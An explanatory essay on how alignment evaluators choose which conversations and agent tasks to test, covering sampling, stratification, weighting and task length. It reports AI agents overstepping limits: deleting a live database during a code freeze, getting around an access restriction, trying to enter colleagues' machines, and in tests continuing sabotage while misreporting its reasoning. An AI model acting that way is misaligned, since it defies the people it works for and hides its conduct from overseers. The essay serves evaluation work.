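# Choosing which conversations and agent tasks to test for AI alignment

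## What is a test context, and why must evaluators choose among them?

An alignment test checks whether an AI system does what its developers and users intend, and whether it avoids conduct they would object to, such as lying about its work or deleting files it had no permission to touch. The system may be a chatbot, which replies in text, or an agent, which can also use tools to do things such as run commands, edit files and send messages. Evaluators put the system into a situation, record what it does and grade the result. They can do this for a few thousand situations, or perhaps a million if each test is short and cheap. After release, people put the system into far more situations than that, and its behaviour varies between them.

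So evaluators have to choose which situations to test. They can sample situations from real use, divide the range of situations into groups and test each group, or search for the situations where the model behaves worst. The same model can look safe or dangerous depending on which method they use.

### The parts of a context

A context is everything that conditions the model's next action. It includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the conversation so far, the tools, the permissions, the environment and the task. Take a medical chatbot and a coding agent:

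| Part | Medical chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Answer questions about medicines; ask about allergies first | No changes during the code freeze without human approval |
| User | A patient on blood thinners who has not mentioned them | An engineer at a small firm |
| Conversation so far | Four exchanges about a headache | Sixty commands and their output |
| Tools | A drug database | A command line, a file editor, a database client |
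| Permissions | Can look things up, cannot prescribe | Can write to the live database |
| Environment | A pharmacy's website | A code repository with failing tests |
| Task | Say whether ibuprofen is safe tonight | Find out why a page loads empty |

*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) describes a real incident similar to the coding case. A coding agent deleted a live production database, including the records of more than a thousand users, during a code freeze and despite instructions to get human approval for any change. The same model with the same bad judgement would not have deleted the database if it had been given read-only permissions.

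*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives a thought experiment about chat in which two medical services run an identical model. One passes each question straight to the model, which answers a question about a drug interaction right away. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone cannot reveal this difference. The paper writes deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), S is the scaffolding of prompts, memory and tools around it, and C covers the users, the task domain and the human oversight. "Context" in the wide sense includes both S and C.

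Evaluators can't assume that a system prompt will affect the next model the way it affected the last one. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran three leading models under four scaffolds and had coders grade the 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold had been used. A scaffold that told the model to help users check its answers raised one model's score to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another's.

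Smaller changes can matter too. Researchers use bare choices between option A and option B to measure a model's values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) embeds these choices in writing tasks, such as a news article or a Reddit post, and finds that the surrounding task changes the model's preferences.

### Populations, samples, strata and weights

The vocabulary for choosing contexts comes from survey statistics. A population is all the contexts the evaluator wants to learn about, for example every session that a coding agent handles in a month. The target distribution describes which contexts occur in that population and how often. A sample is the set of contexts the evaluator tests.

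A stratum is one of the non-overlapping groups into which the evaluator divides the population before sampling, and its weight is its share of the target distribution. Suppose a company's coding agent handles a million sessions a month: 900,000 short edits, 99,000 long sessions in which the agent cannot write to a live database, and 1,000 long sessions in which it can. The weights are 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%. To get an overall failure rate, the evaluator multiplies each stratum's failure rate by its weight and adds the results. This is a deployment-weighted estimate, in which each context counts in proportion to how often it occurs in real use.

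Evaluators can often reach only part of the population they care about. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested unreleased OpenAI models on real ChatGPT conversations. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and left out business accounts, programmers' direct access to the models, and anything with a file attached. They acknowledge that the failure rates they measured mostly describe the remaining conversations.

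How a sample is drawn matters more than its size. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, argue for probability samples, in which every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Conversations that reach human graders through complaints or automatic flags usually fail that condition. To show the effect, they took conversations in which users had rated every response and sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others. They then estimated average satisfaction as if the sampling had been random. The bias was moderate and did not shrink as the samples grew. Larger samples narrowed the confidence intervals around the biased estimate, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

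Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions behind most published scores, raise the same issue. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark includes only a selection of those questions. Evaluators often report a single number without saying which accuracy they mean. Questions similar to the benchmark's can also still differ from those in real use. This gap is central to the argument of Qi and colleagues, who hold that the average that matters is over the distribution of scenarios in deployment, while a benchmark gives an average over its own, narrower distribution.

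### Why nobody can test everything

Evaluators have to choose among contexts because testing every kind would take too many runs. A modest description of a product might include 12 types of user, 5 conversation lengths, 8 tool setups, 4 permission levels, 6 languages and 10 task domains, which combine into 115,200 cells. An evaluator needs about 300 runs without a failure in a cell to say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, so testing every cell would take about 34.6 million runs.

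At ten cents a run, testing one version of one model would cost roughly $3.5 million. Kawano and colleagues cite a cost of $9,337 to put a single model through HELM, a major benchmark suite, and they consider exhaustive evaluation impractical when there are many systems and versions. Logs of real use wouldn't cover every cell either. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, an average of about 11 per cell, but most would fall in a few popular cells and leave thousands empty.

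The grid also makes the problem look easier than it is, because each cell covers many possible contexts. Countless conversations could fit "impatient beginner, long conversation, file access, read-only, Spanish, taxes", and 300 runs cover at most 300 of them. Someone also has to choose the dimensions. Qi and colleagues describe a scenario by its task, tool interface, depth of interaction, environmental constraints, social context and severity of consequences, which only partly overlap with the six dimensions above. Adding one dimension with five levels would increase the grid to 576,000 cells.

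*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calls exhaustive testing of long agent tasks intractable because the number of possible sequences of tool calls multiplies with every step. An agent with ten tools can make twenty calls in 10^20 different sequences, even ignoring the inputs it gives each tool. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of calls, many of which depend on or change files and services outside the conversation.

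In a conversation, the model also writes part of its own context. Suppose a model misreads the user in its second reply and the user complains. The model is then talking to an annoyed user, a context that a better model would not have created. Because the contexts depend on the model being tested, an evaluator can't list them all in advance.

Researchers have measured this by reusing recorded conversations. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents in multi-turn conversations, tests one model on dialogues recorded with another. In one version the new model responds to the recorded user messages, and in the other it receives the entire dialogue and writes only the last reply. The effects were large and went in both directions, so a model's result depended partly on which model's recorded conversations it was given. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) isolates the effect of the assistant's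 own earlier turns by replaying finished conversations with those turns altered and the user's messages unchanged. The design deliberately leaves out how the user would have responded differently to the altered turns.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Williams and colleagues regenerate only one reply per conversation, and in preliminary experiments they found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But their recorded conversations came from earlier models in the same GPT-5 series, and users probably have similar conversations with neighbouring versions of one product. It would be risky to assume the same for two unrelated models or for a long agent task.

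Finally, the population of conversations changes over time. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, found in its March usage report that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. This was partly because students in some countries were on winter break and many new, more casual users had signed up. Usage also varies within a week. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) put personal use at around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. If a model failed only on tax questions, its overall failure rate would have been about eight times as high that day, even though the model hadn't changed.

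Agent use is also changing. In a separate study, Anthropic reported that the longest stretches its coding agent worked without stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came from users handing over longer tasks and not only from better models. Test tasks that match real use when they are chosen could therefore be too short a few months later.

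### How often, whether at all, and where

Evaluators can't test every context, so they must choose a sample. The right sample depends on what they want to know, such as how often a failure will occur, whether it can occur at all, or in which contexts it occurs.

Return to the coding agent with a million sessions a month, and let the failure be changing something the user told it to leave alone. Suppose the true failure rates, which the evaluator doesn't know, are as follows, and that the budget allows 3,000 test runs:

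| Stratum | Sessions a month | True failure rate | Failures a month | Expected failures, 3,000 runs at random | Expected failures, 1,000 runs per stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short edits | 900,000 | 0.01% | 90 | 0.27 | 0.1 |
| Long sessions | 99,000 | 0.1% | 99 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Long sessions, live database | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 0.15 | 50 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.024% | 239 | 0.72 | 51 |

To learn how often the failure occurs, the evaluator should draw sessions at random from real traffic. There is about an even chance that none of the 3,000 runs will show the failure, but that result would still be useful because it suggests an overall rate below about 0.1%. It can't reveal the problem with live databases, though, since only about three of the runs would involve one.

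Testing 1,000 runs in each stratum is a far better way to learn where the failure occurs. Around fifty failures turn up in the live-database sessions, about one in the other long sessions, and probably none in the short edits. But 51 failures in 3,000 runs is 1.7%, about 70 times the true overall rate, and publishing that as the failure rate would cause needless alarm. Applying the weights corrects the distortion, although 1,000 runs are too few to measure the tiny rate in short edits, which account for more than a third of the monthly failures. Dividing the runs so that they both show where failures occur and measure the overall rate requires a separate calculation.

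An evaluator who only wants to know whether the failure can happen should skip both plans and test the live-database sessions directly. At a 5% failure rate, the first failure takes about 20 runs on average, or fewer if the evaluator makes the scenarios harsher, and one genuine failure is enough to show that it can happen. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that it can't. Random sampling works poorly here when failures are very rare. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear among a million simulated ones (the chance is roughly one in ten).

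Qi and colleagues tested 13 systems on 100 scenarios, which they wrote with deliberately difficult traps to distinguish between modern models. In the 22 scenarios about safety, such as a request to send confidential files to a supposed outside auditor, the best system failed 7 times and the worst failed 20. These results are useful for comparing the systems and finding their weak spots, but they are easy to misread as estimates of how often an agent leaks files in an ordinary office, where such traps are less frequent.

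## Which users and conversations should be tested separately?

An evaluator could divide conversations by the number of turns, the user's age or the hour of the day, and most such divisions would waste tests. A stratum is worth having if it meets three conditions:

1. The model's failure rate in it differs from the rate elsewhere.
2. The evaluator can tell that a conversation belongs to it before the model replies.
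3. The evaluator can estimate its weight.

If a model fails in 1% of French conversations and 1% of German ones, testing the two languages separately gives the same result twice. Evaluators have to choose conversations before the new model replies, so they must be able to tell which group a conversation belongs to without seeing the reply. *INSURE-Dial* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) picked 50 recorded calls to health insurers from more than 20,000, stratifying by how each call turned out and how complicated it was. That is a sensible way to choose recordings to annotate, but it wouldn't work for testing a new voice agent, because the outcomes of that agent's calls aren't known yet. A group whose share of deployment conversations is unknown can still be a good place to look for failures, but its result can't go into a deployment-weighted estimate.

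The table gives a rough judgement of which common divisions an evaluator can identify in advance and assign a weight to. Experiments are needed to determine whether behaviour differs between the strata.

| Division | Visible before the reply? | Can the evaluator estimate the weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation length | Yes, if it means turns so far | Yes, from logs |
| Dependence on earlier turns | Partly, from phrases like "which one?" | Roughly |
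| Topic | Usually | Yes, and some developers publish it |
| Emotional state | Only if the user shows it | Poorly |
| User vulnerability | Rarely | Not from logs alone |
| Expertise | Sometimes, from the wording | Poorly |
| Intent | Stated intent only | Depends on the classifier |
| Language | Yes | Yes |

### Conversation length

Length is the easiest of these to measure, and models fail more often in longer conversations. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models as AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner), with 1,300 conversations per model at each of four lengths. The share of conversations with an unsafe reply rose from 9.8% at one turn to 19.7% at three, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven. In 84% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, the first unsafe reply came after the first turn.

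A seven-turn conversation has seven chances to fail, so its higher total failure rate doesn't by itself show that models get worse as they go along. The published shares allow a rough calculation of the risk that a reply is the first unsafe one, given that all the earlier replies were safe. This risk is about 4.6% at turn 1, 6% per turn at turns 2 and 3, 4.7% at turns 4 and 5, and 3% at turns 6 and 7. A constant 4.6% per turn would produce the same 28% total. The late decline doesn't prove that models improve either, because the conversations most prone to failure have dropped out by then. Testing these conversations separately is still useful, because the seven-turn user does face a higher total risk. But an evaluator should report failures per reply as well as per conversation, so that readers don't mistake more chances to fail for worse behaviour.

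In other experiments the risk per reply does change, though not steadily. *TAF-MED* (2026) ran 4,000 three-turn conversations in which the user declares a plan to self-treat. Models gave unsafe replies 26% of the time at the first turn, 63% at the second and 53% at the third. The second-turn rate depended heavily on the user's message. Among conversations that began with a safe reply, the second reply was unsafe 80% of the time when the user drew a comparison with other people and 22% when the user asked about getting the medicine. A single "turn 2" stratum would average over this nearly fourfold difference.

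Single-turn tests don't reliably predict how models rank in longer conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models for problematic social behaviour, such as flattery and posing as human, first on opening messages and then on 229 real conversations of two to five turns. The two rankings correlated at 0.73, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth place to 11th and 14th. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) found almost the same correlation between its single-turn and multi-turn scores, and the model in sixth place on one came first on the other. The absolute rates in *EUDAIMONIA* are harder to interpret, because it included only conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply showed no problematic social behaviour but a later one did.

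### Why length is a confounded stratum

Long conversations tend to be about different topics from short ones. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of transcripts that people shared in return for free chatbot access. Conversations about tutoring and about health or self-care averaged 3.13 turns, and those about relationships and personal reflection averaged 2.96. Translation averaged 1.35 and image creation 1.08. Comparing long conversations with short ones therefore largely means comparing topics such as health and relationships with topics such as translation.

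Suppose a model fails in 2% of health conversations and 0.1% of translations, whatever their length. If health makes up 80% of the long conversations and 20% of the short ones, and translations make up the rest, the failure rates are 1.62% for long conversations and 0.48% for short ones. The long conversations fail more than three times as often, even though length has no effect. The users differ too. Someone who sends forty messages about a break-up differs from a typical user in more than the number of messages they send.

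A conversation's length can also result from the model's behaviour. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a language model played vulnerable users and ended each conversation after ten turns, or earlier if it judged that the chatbot had failed. Under that rule, a short conversation is often one in which the chatbot failed. In real use, a poor reply might drive a user away, while an overly flattering one might keep the user talking. Evaluators should stratify by the number of turns so far, because the final length isn't known before the model replies.

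### Holding the final request fixed

An experimenter can separate the effect of conversation length from the effects of topic and user by keeping the last message the same and changing what came before it. Any consistent difference in the replies must then come from the history.

In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested whether conversation history changes a model's answers, using 180 English conversations, half from a commercial collection and half from PRISM, a public research dataset. Tannenbaum stratified the sample by source, length (64 short, 62 medium and 54 long) and how much the last message seemed to depend on earlier ones. One model answered each final message three times, once with the full conversation, once with no history and once with a summary of the history in up to 160 words. A second model judged whether the answers differed in a way that could change what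 the user does, such as a different recommendation. Differences in tone or detail didn't count.

After weighting, 44.7% of the answers given without history differed materially from those given with it (95% interval 33.8% to 56.1%). The summary reduced this share to 30.8% and almost eliminated the gap in average quality. So a summary can maintain the average quality of answers but still change what they recommend. Without history, the share was 68.5% in the commercial conversations and 35.4% in PRISM, so the pooled figure depends heavily on the mix of sources.

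Dependence on earlier turns was hard to judge from the transcript. Tannenbaum sorted conversations by features such as referring words and constraints that the last message didn't repeat. The rates of material difference were 31% in the low-dependence group, 56% in the medium and 48% in the high. Even messages that looked self-contained often depended on earlier turns. However, each condition got only one answer, so some of the 44.7% is probably the ordinary variation between two runs of the same prompt. A second answer to each full conversation would have measured that variation.

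Earlier conversation can make a model's reply worse even when the user's last message doesn't depend on it. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) placed related but unnecessary exchanges before self-contained requests, then compared each model's reply with its own reply to the request alone. The reply with history should win about half the time if the history makes no difference. Nine of ten models scored below 50%, with GPT-5 Chat at 40%, and only Qwen 3 8B scored above. These are judgements of general quality, so they don't show that history makes replies unsafe.

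Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, separated the amount of history from its content. They put the same questions to 23 models after part of a real coding session and after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. A typical question asked for the model's favourite programming language. After filler a model might say that it has no preferences, while after real work it might say "Python". On a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely the answer kept to the usual assistant style, 17 of the 23 models dropped by at least 0.3 after the real session. The drop was often present at the earliest point measured and didn't grow steadily over thousands of steps. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had a similar effect. For this behaviour, an evaluator needs to test with real work in the context, but probably doesn't need many separate bands of length. (A stated fondness for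 Python is, of course, not much of a harm in itself.)

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the effect of changing single messages. They found the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation and regenerated it twice, once after the user's original message and once after a calmer rewrite of that message. The calmer message produced a much less concerning reply. When they replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one, later replies were also less concerning, and the difference was still detectable five turns later.

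### Topic and emotional state

Evidence also suggests that a conversation's topic matters more than its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured "persona drift", a model's movement away from its default assistant character, using a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). The study covered three open-weight models and four kinds of conversation, with 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. Models stayed close to the assistant character in coding and writing but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This held whichever of three models played the user.

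The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell relative to the assistant character, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Emotional disclosure and pressure on the model to reflect on its own nature moved it away from that character, while bounded tasks and technical questions kept it there. This drift matters to alignment testers mainly because it was moderately correlated (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers at the next turn.

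Models seem to keep to their role in coding conversations here, but not in *ContextEcho*. Both results can be right, since this study looked at replies during simulated coding chats of at most 15 turns, while *ContextEcho* interrupted much longer real sessions with a personal question. A model may keep to its role while it codes and leave it when the subject changes. If so, "coding" is too broad a stratum, and conversations that change subject after coding should be a separate one.

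### Vulnerability, intent, expertise and language

The same reply can be safe for one user and unsafe for a more vulnerable one. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model scored each reply twice, first for a generic user and then with a profile of a particular user. With the profile, the score fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, but stayed level or rose for users with low vulnerability.

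Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users would get better advice if they mentioned their circumstances. They asked regular chatbot users which facts they would disclose, and added up to five of them to the prompts. This raised the score for highly vulnerable users to nearly 4, but still left a gap of about one point. Nobody checked the rater against human experts, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the direction was the same for all three models and both subjects. Since users often don't reveal their vulnerability, evaluators can't rely on finding this group in logs and have to construct it by writing profiles and giving them to the rater.

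A user's vulnerability also interacts with their intent. Weilnhammer and colleagues crossed five psychological vulnerabilities with six intents, such as seeking reassurance or seeking help with a risky plan, and ran each combination three times on each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations. Chatbots behaved worst with simulated users prone to psychosis and mania, and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. But they also gave concerning replies to the last group when the user sought dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky plan. Testing vulnerabilities and intents separately would have missed this. However, crossing them left only three conversations per combination for each chatbot. The simulated users were also instructed to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often chatbots fail in real use.

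For some requests, the user's intent doesn't matter. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) draws on CASE-Bench, in which 21 people judged each of 450 risky queries in a safe context and in an unsafe one. In four of its 45 categories, the context didn't significantly change the judgements, and every query about crimes involving children was judged unsafe in both contexts. Splitting those categories by intent would waste tests. For other requests, the evaluator sees only what the user claims about their intent, and a user with bad intentions can lie.

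There is less controlled evidence on user expertise and language. Kempermann and colleagues include low technical literacy among the signs of vulnerability, so their scores can't isolate its effect. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) reports that median safety scores in Japanese medical conversations fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns, but without results for the same conversations in English, we can't tell whether the drop is specific to Japanese. Translating a fixed set of conversations and comparing failure rates across languages would be a fair test. Until someone has done that for the model being tested, it is reasonable to test languages separately mainly because language is easy to observe.

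### Which strata are common?

Published usage data can supply some of the weights. Ma and colleagues set their Australian conversations beside OpenAI's worldwide figures for ChatGPT:

| Type of use | ChatGPT worldwide | Australian WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.8% | 14.7% |
| Writing | 28.1% | 33.2% |
| Self-expression (chat, relationships, role play) | 7.5% | 16.7% |
| Work-related, any topic | 37.3% | 61.1% |

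An evaluator who took weights from the wrong column would count self-expression at more than twice its worldwide share. Weights also go out of date. In the Australian data, self-expression was generally below 10% until late 2024 and reached 60% in June 2025. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages and that programming accounts for 4.2%.

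The emotional conversations that cause so much trouble in the experiments make up only 7.5% of messages, but at 2.5 billion messages a day, that is almost 190 million.

The published figures leave out some populations. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers consumer plans but excludes business and education products and the coding agent Codex, so its figures can't be used to weight agent tests. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports each language's share of users, counting each user under the language they use most often in their messages. If speakers of one language send twice as many messages as others, their share of users understates their share of conversations.

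Most weights come from a classifier that labels conversations, sometimes wrongly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, checked its labels by hand. Agreement on the purpose of a conversation (work, coursework or personal) was high, with a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on whether the user was asking, doing or expressing was lower, at 0.55. Only 35% of the conversations labelled "expressing" belonged there. If such a classifier put 10% of conversations in that stratum, the true share would be 3.5% plus any "expressing" conversations it had labelled as something else.

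### Finding strata nobody listed

Many of these studies start from a list of imagined users, and such lists have gaps. *The Assistant Axis* used five personas for each kind of conversation, and Kempermann and colleagues used three profiles per theme and level of vulnerability. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that 30 profiles can't capture how age, education, language and culture shape the way people express distress, and they describe their results as a lower bound on the risk. A model may also fail to play the listed users faithfully.

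Invented messages can each be realistic and still cover the wrong mix of topics. Huang and colleagues supplemented real messages with rewritten ones, and seven annotators couldn't tell which were real. Yet the largest topic was small talk among the real messages (48%) and personal development among the rewritten ones (46%). GPT-4o committed slightly fewer violations than Claude Opus 4.6 on the real messages (35% against 37%) but far more on the rewritten ones (42% against 28%). Most of the models kept roughly the same order, but the choice between those two would have depended on which set was used.

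Clustering derives categories from the conversations instead. A program turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups messages whose numbers are close together. People then read examples from each group and name it. *The Assistant Axis* applied this to 15,000 simulated user messages per model and found a difference within the prepared category "writing", which had looked safe on average. Requests to edit a text kept models in the assistant character, while requests to write in a particular author's voice made them drift from it. *How People Use ChatGPT* ran a similar procedure on real conversations, separately for each country, and also used a fixed list of 24 topics.

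Researchers can also find categories to test separately by reading conversations. Ma and colleagues read 100 conversations that mentioned Australian matters and used them to create categories, including consumer services, housing, and legal and government matters. A stratum called "seeking information" would hide failures such as a model confidently explaining American consumer law to someone in Sydney.

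Even a list built from real failures will be incomplete. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) identified six recurring kinds of failure in a large Chinese chatbot, such as forgetting that the user has a cat and recommending lilies, which are poisonous to cats. The researchers then checked 1,875 more conversations from a pool of likely problem cases. Of the 1,354 with a real problem, 47.5% fitted one of the six kinds. Most of the rest were failures the list was not meant to cover, such as invented facts and broken tool calls, but an evaluator who tested only for the six kinds would have missed them.

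Clusters group messages by meaning, which may not match differences in how the model behaves, so the evaluator still has to check that failure rates differ between clusters. This check needs new conversations because, among 50 clusters with identical true failure rates, a test at the usual 5% level will flag two or three as unusual by chance.

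## Which tool setups and task lengths should be tested separately?

An agent that misjudges a request may delete a database table or email a customer, whereas a chatbot would write a bad reply. Evaluators therefore need to stratify agent tests by what the agent can do and how long it works, as well as by user and topic. Few public sources show how common each stratum is. One is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and of sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The last column of the table gives its figures.

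| Dimension | Contexts to compare | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A command line alone, or with email and payments | Software engineering makes up nearly 50% of calls |
| Access | Read-only, or read and write | 80% of calls come from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions |
| Reversibility | Drafting an email, or sending it | 0.8% of calls appear irreversible |
| Approval | A person approves every action, or none | New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, very experienced users in over 40% |
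| System prompt | "Ask if unsure", or "solve it yourself" | None |
| Tool failures | Every tool works, or the database times out | None |
| Other agents | The agent works alone, or hands work to others | None |
| Task length | A one-line fix, or an overnight job | The median turn lasts about 45 seconds |

The 0.8% figure is the share of calls that are irreversible, but an evaluator who samples whole sessions needs the share of sessions that contain such a call. Suppose each session contains 100 calls. If irreversible calls occur independently at random, about 55% of sessions contain at least one. If they all occur in sessions that do nothing else, such as mass mailings, only 0.8% of sessions contain any. Anthropic can't reliably link its customers' separate requests into sessions, so the true share could be anywhere in between.

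The dimensions are also correlated, so multiplying their separate shares gives the wrong weight for a combination. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of all calls, but in 87% of those on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. Multiplying would assume that 27% of highly complex calls run without a person, when the figure is at least 33%. It may be higher because the model that labelled the calls sometimes marked a person as involved when there was none. Users can also monitor an agent whose actions they approve automatically. New users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A test in which the simulated user approves everything and never steps in therefore covers only part of the automatic-approval stratum.

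Tool failures matter because a broken tool can block the permitted way to finish a task and leave the agent to look for another. Benchmarks mostly leave them out. Qi and colleagues judged that none of seven well-known benchmarks made operational constraints a core target, though two tested them in part, and that none covered social context meaningfully. They also propose simulations with several agents to look for collusion and for agents that comply too readily with an unsafe authority.

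### Four measures of task length

The length of a task can mean the time a skilled person would need, the number of steps the model takes, the number of tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) it processes, or the time that passes on the clock. Here are four invented tasks:

| Task | Human working time | Model steps | Tokens | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one clause in a 900-page contract | 8 hours | 3 | 600,000 | 2 minutes |
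| Retrain a small model overnight | 20 minutes | 8 | 15,000 | 9 hours |
| Reformat 300 spreadsheets with one script | 5 hours | 6 | 20,000 | 1 minute |
| Track down an intermittent bug | 3 hours | 180 | 900,000 | 50 minutes |

Suppose a task is "long" if it takes more than an hour of human work, 50 steps, 200,000 tokens or 30 minutes of elapsed time. Only the bug task is long by all four measures. The contract task is long by human work and tokens, the spreadsheet task only by human work, and the retraining task only by elapsed time.

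The right measure of task length depends on which failure the evaluator is worried about. The number of steps, like the number of turns in a conversation, shows how many chances the agent has to do something wrong. If an agent takes a harmful action in one step out of 10,000, it does so at least once in about 0.2% of 20-step tasks and 18% of 2,000-step tasks. The number of tokens shows how much text separates the model from an early instruction. The time a person would need for the task is a rough guide to its difficulty, and so to how often the agent will get stuck and may take a shortcut. Elapsed time matters when the user steps away or someone else changes the files during the task.

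Elapsed time also depends on hardware and settings. Anthropic offers a mode that generates text 2.5 times as fast. A turn that spends 50 minutes generating text would take 20 minutes in that mode and drop out of the "long" stratum, even though the model did the same things.

A test's limits on turns and tokens can create a similar problem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated cybersecurity challenges for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs hit the million-token limit before the turn limit, which almost never happened with the other models. It took an early step towards an unsanctioned attack in 27% of runs but a later step in only 6%, while the other models' rates for the two steps were closer together. The researchers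 suspect longer tests would have shown more misconduct.

### How long agents work in practice

Anthropic's published data measure the elapsed time of each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. One turn can therefore contain many tool calls. The median turn took about 45 seconds in early 2026 and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, but one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The recent growth in turn length was almost entirely among the longest turns, and nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly level.

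A random sample of 1,000 turns has about a 37% chance of including none that long. The data also cover only interactive use of one coding product, and agents that run unattended may work for much longer.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 42 minutes because it measures human working time, and a model might finish a five-hour task in ten minutes. Anthropic also warns against comparing the two directly, but it thinks that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle.

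Alignment tests usually limit the number of steps rather than the time. AISI's replays of a real incident, described below, allowed 50 "turns", meaning steps of roughly one model action and its result each. If an agent takes ten seconds per step, which is only a guess, the median turn in Claude Code contains four or five steps and a 42-minute turn contains about 250. A 50-step test would then be much longer than the median turn but only a fifth as long as the 42-minute one. The persona-drift conversations, with at most 15 exchanges, would be shorter still. Developers could show how these tests compare with real use by publishing the number of steps in real sessions.

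Evaluators can shorten long tests by starting partway through a task. When a long run fills a model's context window, the software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues started their simulated challenges with such a summary, describing earlier failed attempts. This puts the model in the position of an agent that has been stuck for hours, but someone other than the model chose what happened in those hours.

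That choice can affect the result. In other 2026 tests, UK AISI gave models work histories that already included reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match what it told users, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models.

### Failures that only long tasks revealed

OpenAI found a gap of this kind in its own tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a general-purpose model trained to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not captured.

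In one case, the user told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the task's instructions were to publish them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model followed the task's instructions and got around a restriction on outside access to do so. Earlier models had given up on that part. The same scenario can be short for a model that stops at an obstacle and very long for one that keeps trying. An evaluator can therefore infer little about the second model from the first model's clean record, because the first never reached the later steps.

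OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, a previous weakness, and added a monitor that follows the whole run. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

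Two of the missed cases started when something went wrong in the environment. In one, every command hung, and the model tried to stop all the processes it had permission to stop. In the other, a resource had disappeared, and the model tried to get into other machines, including some that belonged to the user's colleagues. A test suite in which every tool always works would probably not have produced either case.

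OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It didn't publish failure rates, and it changed the model, the monitoring and the tests together, so outsiders can't tell how much the new tests contributed. Still, the case is good evidence for OpenAI's view that test runs should match deployment runs in length.

### Changing one thing in a scenario

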